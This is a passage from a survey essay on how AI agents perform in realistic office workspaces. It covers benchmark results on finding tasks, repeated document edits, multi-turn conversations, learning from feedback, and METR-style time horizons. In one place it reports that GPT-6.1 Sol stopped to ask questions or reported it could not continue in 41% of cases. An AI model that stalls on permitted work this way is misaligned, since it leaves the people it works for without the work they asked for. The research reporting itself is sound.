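Park and colleagues then rearranged the documents of one of these benchmarks, OfficeQA Pro, without changing the questions. Tang and colleagues class it as a benchmark with supplied files, but Park and colleagues gave their agents the whole collection to search, so it worked more like a workspace. The agents needed three to six search turns per run when the files had descriptive names and sat in a single folder, and seven to sixteen when the files had random names and sat in a deep folder tree. How tidily a company keeps its files therefore affects how much work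 an agent has to do, and a benchmark that supplies the right files cannot measure this effect.

It is less clear whether clutter also makes the results worse. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, adding irrelevant files led an agent to take more actions but barely reduced the quality of its work. This agrees with the PharmaCo result that extra files did little harm once the agents had found the evidence. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put distracting files and faulty data into workspaces rebuilt from real user sessions, and some agents coped much worse than others. The kind of clutter may explain why these results differ, because an outdated copy of the right file is harder to recognize as clutter than an irrelevant file.

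### Finding out which tasks exist

In all these tests, someone at least tells the agent what to do. Employees often have to work that out from their messages. One request may already have been answered, another may be meant for a colleague, and a third may be mentioned in passing in a long chat.

Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBuddy*, tested this part of the work at Microsoft. They simulated six months in a company, with consistent mail, chats, calendars, documents and business records. An agent looks at one employee's workspace on one day and lists what the employee still has to do. The evaluation software compares the lists with 120 hidden tasks. Recall is the share of hidden tasks the agent lists. Precision is the number of correct entries divided by the correct entries plus the mistakes. A new session then tries to carry out each task the agent found, and the software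 checks what changed in the workspace. Tasks the agent missed score zero.

Seventeen models had overall scores between 23% and 70%. Four of them show how differently they got there:

| | Recall | Precision | Score on the tasks it found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 90.5% | 73.9% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.1% | 60.5% | 67.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 90.4% | 54.8% | 54.1% |
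| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3% | 32.1% | 47.1% | 23.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, overlooked half of the 120 tasks, which accounted for 65% of the credit it lost. The five best models each overlooked only three to nine tasks, which accounted for 7% to 20% of their lost credit. They lost the rest while doing the work. As models improve, then, overlooked tasks account for a smaller share of the lost credit.

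GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly every task but came seventh overall because in 41% of cases it stopped to ask a question or reported that it could not continue. This scoring is harsh. In one case, GPT-6 Luna, a smaller related model, read two requests from the same person on the same day. One was to send all unsent invoices with at least a certain balance, and the other was to send those due before that day. They were meant as separate jobs, but the model took them for two versions of one instruction, asked which applied, and got no credit for either. A careful new employee might well have asked the same question.

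False alarms have little effect on the overall score, because only correct entries go on to the second session. The agents listed 1,663 tasks that were not theirs to do. Of these, 60% were requests that someone had already answered and 28% were requests to a colleague. An agent that lists a closed request as open might send an invoice twice in a real company, but it loses nothing in the overall score. Grok 4.7 could therefore come fourth even though, of the finished requests it listed, it treated 88% as unfinished.

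### Once the evidence is in hand

Much of this evidence could support simpler benchmarks. In PharmaCo, agents that had read the evidence did about equally well in a folder of nine files and a workspace of hundreds. On KramaBench, most of the difficulty remained after the agents had the right sources, and the best models in the simulated company lost most of their credit on tasks they had already found. Perhaps benchmarks can test search separately, and a test that supplies the evidence measures the rest of the work well.

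The results support this for supplied-files benchmarks, up to a point. Scores on those benchmarks indicate how well an agent uses good material, which seems to be the larger part of the difficulty for strong agents. But none of these experiments put the evidence into a single prompt and took away the tools, so they don't support the stronger claim that a test like MMLU or the subscriber question measures the rest of the work.

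Predicting an agent's score in a full workspace from its score with supplied files requires knowing how often it finds the evidence itself, and this varies between agents. When experts picked the files in PharmaCo, access to evidence rose by 12.8 points for Claude Opus 5 and by 17.5 points for Grok 4.6, so no single deduction from a supplied-files score would be right for both.

Mistakes in finding material can also cause mistakes later in the work. Someone in the simulated company asked to be told by email which computing jobs had failed and why. GPT-5.6 Sol found the task but left the email requirement out of its summary. The session that carried out the task identified both failed jobs with the correct reasons and error codes, but it sent them by chat and so scored zero. Claude Opus 5.5 emailed the same facts and got full marks. Chen and colleagues count the zero as a failure of execution,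 although the error was in reading the request.

A benchmark that supplies the right files also spares the agent from deciding when to stop looking. In a full workspace the agent must make that decision, usually with no sign that it has stopped too early. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs in which an older system, DS-STAR, had scored zero on three data-analysis benchmarks. In 405 of them, DS-STAR had delivered a result with no sign of trouble. The most common fault in such results was a wrong scope or selection of data, which includes picking the wrong part of the right file. RADAR's checks are good at catching faulty steps in the analysis. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered results with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR, but errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%.

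## Acting on files that change and learning from feedback

An agent that has found the right workbook still has to edit it and then keep working with the edited version. One-shot benchmarks don't test this, because a model that makes a mistake on one item loses the point and starts the next item with a clean prompt.

Suppose an agent updates the revenue forecast. It picks the right workbook and finds the email that raises the monthly cancellation rate from 2% to 3%. But the workbook also contains the card company's 2% fee on each payment, and the agent changes both rates to 3%. Revenue for the quarter is correct at $582,180. The fees come to $17,465.40 instead of $11,643.60, so revenue after fees is $5,821.80 too low.

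The script then reads the workbook and copies the wrong figure into the report. If the head of sales later asks how much money is left for advertising, the agent opens the same file and uses the wrong figure again. Rereading the file won't help much, since 3% is a plausible fee and the cell doesn't show its old value. In its closing message, the agent correctly reports that the cancellation rate is now 3%.

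To catch this error reliably, a grader has to compare the workspace before and after the run. Eₜ must contain the requested change, and everything that doesn't follow from that change should be as it was in E₀. Checking the files instead of the reply is only part of this comparison. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na et al., 2026) uses a grader for office tasks that ignores an agent's claim to have updated a file and opens the file itself. But the grader is also instructed not to penalise faults that no criterion mentions, so it would miss the wrong fee unless a criterion covered it.

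*ProdPilot* (2026) describes a system for getting AI-written software ready for release and tests whether repairs cause side effects. In ten trials, agents built on Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 had to repair a program that broke a particular rule. The rule's own checker tested whether the repair had worked, and a full audit then checked whether the program now failed any rules it had passed before. All ten repairs worked, and the audit found no new failures. Ten trials are too few to estimate how often agents cause side effects, but they show that a benchmark can check for them automatically when the rules are explicit.

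### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures what happens to a document when a model edits it repeatedly. The benchmark uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, with five to ten editing tasks for each document. Every task comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one case, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original content, so the benchmark can measure damage without needing a correct answer written for each task.

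Let s be the original document and ŝ the version that exists after k edits, or k/2 round trips. The score is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where sim is 100% if the two versions have the same content. Each field has its own version of sim. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and gives them weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Turning 200 g of butter into 800 g lowers the score severely, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g costs nothing.

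A standard run has ten round trips, or 20 edits. For each edit, the model gets the current documents as text, plus 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of related documents it doesn't need, and returns the edited files. Each edit is a new session with no memory of the previous ones, so the main experiment is a chain of one-shot prompts, each containing the files from the previous reply. The experiment adds very little to the one-shot format except lasting edits, so it is a good test of how they alone affect a score.

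| | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

All 19 models damaged the documents, by 50% on average after 20 edits. Longer runs caused further damage, though at a slower rate, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7% after 100 edits. Damage also increased with document size. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on 1,000-token documents but 59.9% on 10,000-token ones.

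Average scores fall gradually, but about 80% of the total damage comes from sudden large failures. In single runs, models got through many round trips almost without error and then lost 10 points or more in one. By the twentieth edit, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such failure. Weaker models mostly deleted content. The strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, as the agent did with the card fee, and these are harder to notice than a missing page.

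Laban and colleagues warn that results after two edits don't always predict results after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. This pair is unusual, though. Across all 19 models, the rankings after two and 20 edits are nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (identical rankings would give 1). The short test therefore ranks the models well, but it doesn't show how much damage they will do over many edits, which someone deciding whether to hand over a ledger needs to know.

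The researchers also gave four GPT models a basic harness for reading and writing files and running code. After 20 edits, all four scored lower with tools than without them, by 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. With tools, the models had to read two to five times as much text, and they often rewrote files directly instead of changing them with code. These results are weak evidence against tools in general, because DELEGATE-52 leaves out edits that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

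In DELEGATE-52, removing the unneeded documents improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. In the PharmaCo experiment, extra files did little harm once the agents had found the evidence. The two results are compatible because PharmaCo's agents did one task at a time and chose which files to open, whereas in DELEGATE-52 the extra text was in every prompt and its effects built up.

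Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of task success or user satisfaction. It adds that commercial products have verification steps and human oversight that the experiment lacked. The 19 models tested are also no longer the best available. GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%, so today's leading models probably do less damage than any of those tested.

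Python code survived best, with 17 of the 19 models returning it intact. But reversible edits may be an easy test for code, because the program never has to do anything new. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on tasks whose requirements changed over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code lost behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. Many losses followed requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs.

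### One request in several messages

A conversation also has a state, because each reply depends on what the user and the model have already written, including the model's mistakes. Researchers can study this effect by keeping a task's content fixed and changing only how the user delivers it.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, including HumanEval and GSM8K, and split each into small pieces. For the subscriber question, the first message would ask for the revenue over three months, and later messages would mention the 4,000 subscribers, the $50 price and the 3% who cancel. They tested 15 models on each instruction in three forms: the original, all the pieces in one list, and one piece per message. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance when given the list, so the rewording did little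 harm. When they got one piece per message, performance fell by 39% on average.

The models' best runs got only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on the wrong answer. For example, a model that hasn't yet been given the cancellations might put the subscribers' revenue at $600,000, then adjust that figure when it gets them instead of starting again.

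In a further test on four of the six task types, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6% when the user repeated all the pieces in a final message. The model scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces in a single list with no conversation before it. Since the final message also contained everything the model needed, the remaining gap must come from the earlier conversation.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones cope better. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested later models on four benchmarks and added users who change their minds. GPT-5.5 had these scores:

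| | School maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| User adds details twice | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| User corrects details twice | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| User changes the task twice | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Adding details later most closely matches the 2025 experiment. It now lowers GPT-5.5's score by only three to six points on three of the benchmarks, but by 19 on search. The conversations were shorter than most of those in 2025, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement, since GPT-4o had already done much worse with only two messages. Changing the task is now the greater problem in maths and database queries.

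The software results are less certain. They come from 50 tasks, so six points amount to three tasks. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software when the user made all six changes. But Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per message, and a higher limit might have raised some of their scores.

Spreading a request over several messages can also affect what a system finds. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, most of them connected to a search system that looked up documents after every message. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points in conversation.

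### Searching files that the agent has edited

Many agents search text copies extracted in advance from PDFs and workbooks, but edit the original files. After an agent corrects the cancellation rate in the forecast, a search of the text copy may still return the old rate of 2%. The agent could then undo its own correction or write a summary that contradicts the workbook.

StagedWorkspace, the system that Hua and colleagues built, addresses this problem as follows:

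- Each text copy carries a hash of the file it came from. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes when the file does.
- After each batch of actions that changes files, the harness computes the hashes again. If a file's hash no longer matches, the harness marks the text copy as stale and extracts a new one in the background.
- Until the new copy is ready, a search can still return the old text, but with a label telling the agent that it is out of date.

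The system also lists the differences between the starting files W₀ and the current files Wₜ:

Δₜ = δ(W₀, Wₜ)

In the forecast, this list would show two changed percentages where the agent meant to change one.

Hua and colleagues tested parts of the system separately. On OfficeQA Pro, GPT-5.4 answered 64.7% of questions correctly when it had the original files and text copies, 58.6% with text copies only and 52.6% with originals only. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional tasks with about 166 files per folder, having both also gave the best average score for all three models tested. On the 57 APEX-Agents tasks that involve editing files, letting the agent see the list of changes before submission raised the three models' scores by 2.5, 3.8 and 8.5 points.

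These results support giving agents both forms of a file and a list of their edits. But they don't measure the benefit of keeping the text copies up to date, because the researchers never switched that function off. OfficeQA Pro couldn't have measured it anyway, since its questions don't require the agent to edit anything. How often outdated search results mislead agents is therefore still unknown, although the risk is clear from how these systems work.

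### What feedback adds

Lasting edits and scattered instructions mostly make agents do worse than a one-shot score would suggest, but a workspace also helps the agent by giving it feedback. If the forecast script crashes, the agent gets an error message and can fix the fault, whereas a model that has to write the script in a single reply must get it right the first time.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared single-turn and agentic performance on an office proficiency exam. In a single turn, GPT-5.5 scored 36.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.6%. As agents with up to an hour per task, GPT-5.5 in Codex reached 68.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code reached 53.0%. The one-shot scores greatly understated what both models could do and gave no sign of the almost 16-point difference between them as agents.

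It is not clear how much of this gain came from feedback, because the agents also had more tools, a more elaborate harness and the chance to try again. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) isolated one of these factors in program repair by varying only whether an agent in the same harness could run code. Claude Code solved 64% of the tasks when it could run code freely and 63% when it couldn't run any, and it used 56% fewer tokens when it couldn't. Many repairs took a single edit in either case. Between 81% and 100% of the failed repairs had passed the agent's own checks. However, an agent that can't run code can still explore a repository, so this comparison doesn't show what would happen with a single prompt and a single reply.

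Error messages seem to help more on problems that models often fail. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models did substantially better on 32 such problems when they received error messages and details of failed tests than they did with a single attempt. But a model that tries several times will sometimes succeed by chance. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared repair with fresh attempts by the same model, and found that small code models did better when they started again without the feedback. A fair test of feedback therefore has to give repair and fresh attempts the same budget.

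### Learning over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) made this comparison as part of a much larger study of how agents improve while they work. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software engineering, mathematical proofs and professional documents. Human experts took an average of 57.2 hours per task, and agents can work on each task for at least 12 hours.

The agent can get feedback by running its own tests any number of times or by submitting its work to a separate judge, which has hidden tests or grading criteria and returns scores or comments. The harness also grades the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result.

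Five models attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, while GPT-5.5 rose from 36.8 to 48.4. Most of the improvement came early. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours, but only 0.4 in the last two. The researchers describe the average with the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β controls how sharply the score rises. The curve fits the averages very closely, and a version fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within about one point. Other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, so the exact formula matters less than the steady slowing. The curve also applies only to averages over many tasks. Single tasks have long plateaus and sudden jumps.

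One experiment tested whether agents learn from feedback or just get lucky more often in a longer run. Claude Opus 4.8 had twelve hours for each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1. Keeping its files and the record of earlier feedback therefore gave the agent an advantage that repeated attempts did not.

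A model's first attempt can be a poor guide to how fast it learns. The researchers picked 18 tasks because models had similar starting scores on them, around 7 points. Over the next two hours, GPT-5.5 gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the result doesn't show how common such a difference is. But on these tasks, a test that stopped at the first attempt would not have measured most of the improvement from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.5.

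In one task, feedback helped a GPT-5.5 agent reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves. After the agent had worked on the signal for several hours, the judge's separate scores showed that it had most to gain on the motion of the two objects that produced the waves, a part worth 30% of the total score. The agent concentrated on that part and raised its score there from 64.2 to 89.0 in about an hour. Over the whole run it submitted 224 versions, of which only 27 clearly improved its best result. Much of this kind of progress depends on having a judge that can grade so many versions, and few managers would do that for a revenue forecast.

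### Which way a one-shot score errs

Agents improve with time in EdgeBench and do more damage with time in DELEGATE-52, partly because the two benchmarks score work differently. EdgeBench records the best score so far, so an agent that ruins its work in the tenth hour keeps its score from the ninth. DELEGATE-52 starts with an intact document, which a model can only preserve or damage, and gives no feedback. Office work has features of both, because a worker may learn about some mistakes within seconds and about others only when a customer complains.

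The second premise is therefore right that one-shot benchmarks leave out how actions change the state, but this doesn't mean their scores are too high. Whether they are too high or too low depends largely on whether the agent can see its mistakes in the workspace. A script that crashes produces an error message, but a report with the wrong card fee looks normal. The office exam had both kinds of mistake. As agents, the two models wrote code that ran without crashing 98% to 99% of the time, and they lost many of their remaining points on mistakes that don't cause error messages, such as wrong colours and style names.

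No single correction would turn a one-shot score into an agent's score. On the office exam, the agent score was higher than the one-shot score by 32.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 16.4 points for Claude Opus 4.7. In DELEGATE-52, the correction would have to be negative, because GPT-5.4's editing score fell 22.8 points from the first round trip to the tenth.

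## Why length changes what is measured

In DELEGATE-52, documents accumulated damage over successive edits. The argument's third premise is that errors also accumulate in long tasks generally, so an agent can get nearly every step right and still fail. How much this matters depends on how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and on how task length is defined.

### Hours, steps and tokens

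Researchers measure a task's horizon by the time a skilled person would need, the number of steps an agent takes, or the number of tokens it processes. A task can be long by one of these measures and short by another.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, give figures for both steps and tokens. Their benchmark has 32 scenarios, such as building a board game or researching a company, and each scenario consists of one to five linked tasks. An average scenario takes about 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of running time. They compare it with other agent benchmarks, and dividing their two columns gives the third:

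| | Average turns | Average tokens | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | 22.5 | 10,000 | 444 |
| Toolathlon | 26.8 | 15,000 | 560 |
| UltraHorizon | 60 | 200,000 | 3,333 |
| AgencyBench | 90 | 1,000,000 | 11,111 |

AgencyBench is four times as long as GAIA2 in turns but 100 times as long in tokens. Token counts can grow much faster than turn counts because the harness sends the model the whole history at every call. If each call adds 250 tokens, the history is 22,500 tokens long after 90 calls, but the model has read about a million tokens in total. Doubling the number of calls would roughly quadruple that total. A token count therefore depends on the harness and on whether the researchers count text again each time the model rereads it.

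The comparison also depends on whether calls are counted per scenario or per task. The 32 scenarios contain 138 tasks, so a task takes about 21 calls on average, roughly as many as GAIA2.

Neither count shows how long a person would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent often writes a program in one go, while a person would write a little, run it and look something up.

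### How errors multiply

One AgencyBench scenario shows how an error can carry over from one task to the next. The agent builds Gomoku, a game in which five stones in a row win, starting with the board and then adding moves, win detection, saved games with a scoreboard, and a diagnostic panel. In the example Li and colleagues describe, the win-detection function crashed in the third task. Two judging models still gave the work 7 and 6 out of 10. The pass mark is 6, so under the benchmark's rules the simulated user would not have sent back a complaint. In the fourth task, win detection was still broken, and the new scoreboard didn't work either.

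A simple model shows how such errors add up. Let p be the probability that an agent gets one step right and n the number of steps. If any error ruins the task, then

probability of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

Agents also repair some of their errors. Let r be the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs before they do any harm. Only the others count, so the effective accuracy per step is

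p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

If an agent with 99% per-step accuracy catches 80% of its errors, its effective per-step accuracy p′ is 1 − 0.01 × 0.2, or 99.8%. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%.

| Effective accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 14% | 346 |
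| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n. For a required success rate s, the longest task the agent can manage is

H = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to an exam score, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times longer.

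An exam can easily miss such a gain. If the 164 problems in HumanEval were steps of this kind, the 99% model would fail one or two of them on average and get a perfect score about one time in five. The 99.9% model would usually get a perfect score.

The model assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, and that every unrepaired error makes the task fail. Office work doesn't fit these assumptions well. In the revenue forecast, listing the files in the folder is much easier than deciding which workbook is the live one. An agent that picks the wrong workbook will get many later steps wrong as a result. A misspelt heading, even if it is never corrected, leaves the forecast usable.

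The repair rate also varies with the kind of error, because an agent notices a crash far more often than a wrong card fee. If half of its errors cause crashes and it repairs all of those but no others, r is 50%, and reading error messages more carefully can't raise it.

### Adding up numbers for a long time

Sinha and colleagues tested the model's assumptions with a task that is hard only because it is long. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the LLM gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All steps are about equally hard, and the LLM needs neither outside knowledge nor a plan of its own.

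The researchers first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

The models' accuracy on individual steps fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones. Even when all the earlier answers were right, most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history does some harm by itself. The models also made more new mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after 100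 correct turns, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

Self-conditioning means that errors aren't independent, so the simple formula is too optimistic for these models. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and get the right total at least 80% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 numbers and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the simple formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,940. Both models would have scored nearly 100% on a test with one step per question.

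An agent that can run code would add the numbers with a short program, so these lengths are weak evidence of how long an agent could work in an office. The scoring also gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But they also found self-conditioning in agent benchmarks, including GAIA and WebShop.

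### METR's time horizon

METR measures length in human time, and its method has four steps:

1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks.
2. It runs an agent on each task six times and records how often the agent succeeds.
3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time t:

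   S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

4. It finds the points where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The 50% horizon is h. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), so it depends on how steeply the curve falls.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the method in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 50% horizon means that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 59 minutes, not that it worked for 59 minutes.

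Horizons have since grown so much that METR has trouble measuring them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of these are guesses, and that the best models complete nearly every task in the suite. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

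In November 2026 METR updated its measurements using a new suite of much longer tasks. It reported them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is a good reason to treat such a figure as approximate.

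The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

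The choice of tasks also affects the estimated time horizon. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) points out that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and that hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. By this reckoning, METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

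METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained, has a clear goal, and can be scored automatically. The people whose times serve as the human baseline know as little about the project as a new hire would, so an experienced employee might be much faster. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

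Some tasks in the new suite require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's data with those from OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% success, the METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the METR figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks. Still, METR's own findings on messy tasks would predict a difference in this direction.

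### Does the risk of failure stay the same?

METR's data can also test whether errors really multiply at a steady rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simple model with minutes of human work in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, then

S(t) = 0.5^(t / h)

The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 0.25 times, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

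Human success fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. At a constant failure rate, fewer than 1% of attempts at the 12-hour tasks would have succeeded. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about agents. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

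S(t) = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. If these estimates are right, agents do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones than a half-life model predicts.

The choice of curve matters a great deal to anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time. Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, at one twentieth of what METR's logistic curve implies, and METR's data don't show which curve is right.

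Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the data can't show a falling risk because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It then succeeds at 56% of two-hour tasks. If the risk were the same for all tasks, it would succeed at 31% of four-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 41%. The risk is constant within every task, but it seems to fall with length because more and more of the successes come from the easy tasks.

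Running the same task several times helps to separate these explanations. If failure is mostly bad luck, an agent will often succeed in one run and fail in the next, but if tasks differ in difficulty, the runs will tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that all runs of a task in METR's data had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

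Zhao used this agreement to estimate k within tasks. For five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates are evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks with measured times, the result was inconclusive for all ten leading models. These estimates assume that a long task is like a short one that continues. Nobody can check this assumption with METR's data, because each task has only one length. Checking it would require an experiment in which agents attempt the same task at several lengths.

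The evidence supports the simple model's general claim that success falls with length, but not its exact numbers. The estimate of 37% success over 100 steps shows how sensitive long tasks are to small error rates, but it isn't a forecast for any real agent.

### Once or every time

Length is not the only reason why small error rates matter. A company may need an agent to do a short task correctly again and again. Researchers use two opposite measures for repeated attempts. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

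pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If p is 80%, pass@8 is 99.9997% and pass^8 is 17%. Pass@8 is relevant when the good attempt is easy to identify, as it is when a program can run thorough tests on code. Pass^8 is relevant to the revenue forecast, because a company that updates it every quarter needs eight correct forecasts in two years. An agent that gets each one right 80% of the time has only a 17% chance of getting all eight right.

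Codex's 77.5% on HumanEval was a pass@100 score. AgencyBench uses pass@k differently, for the share of tasks that reach the pass mark within k rounds of feedback, so later attempts build on earlier ones.

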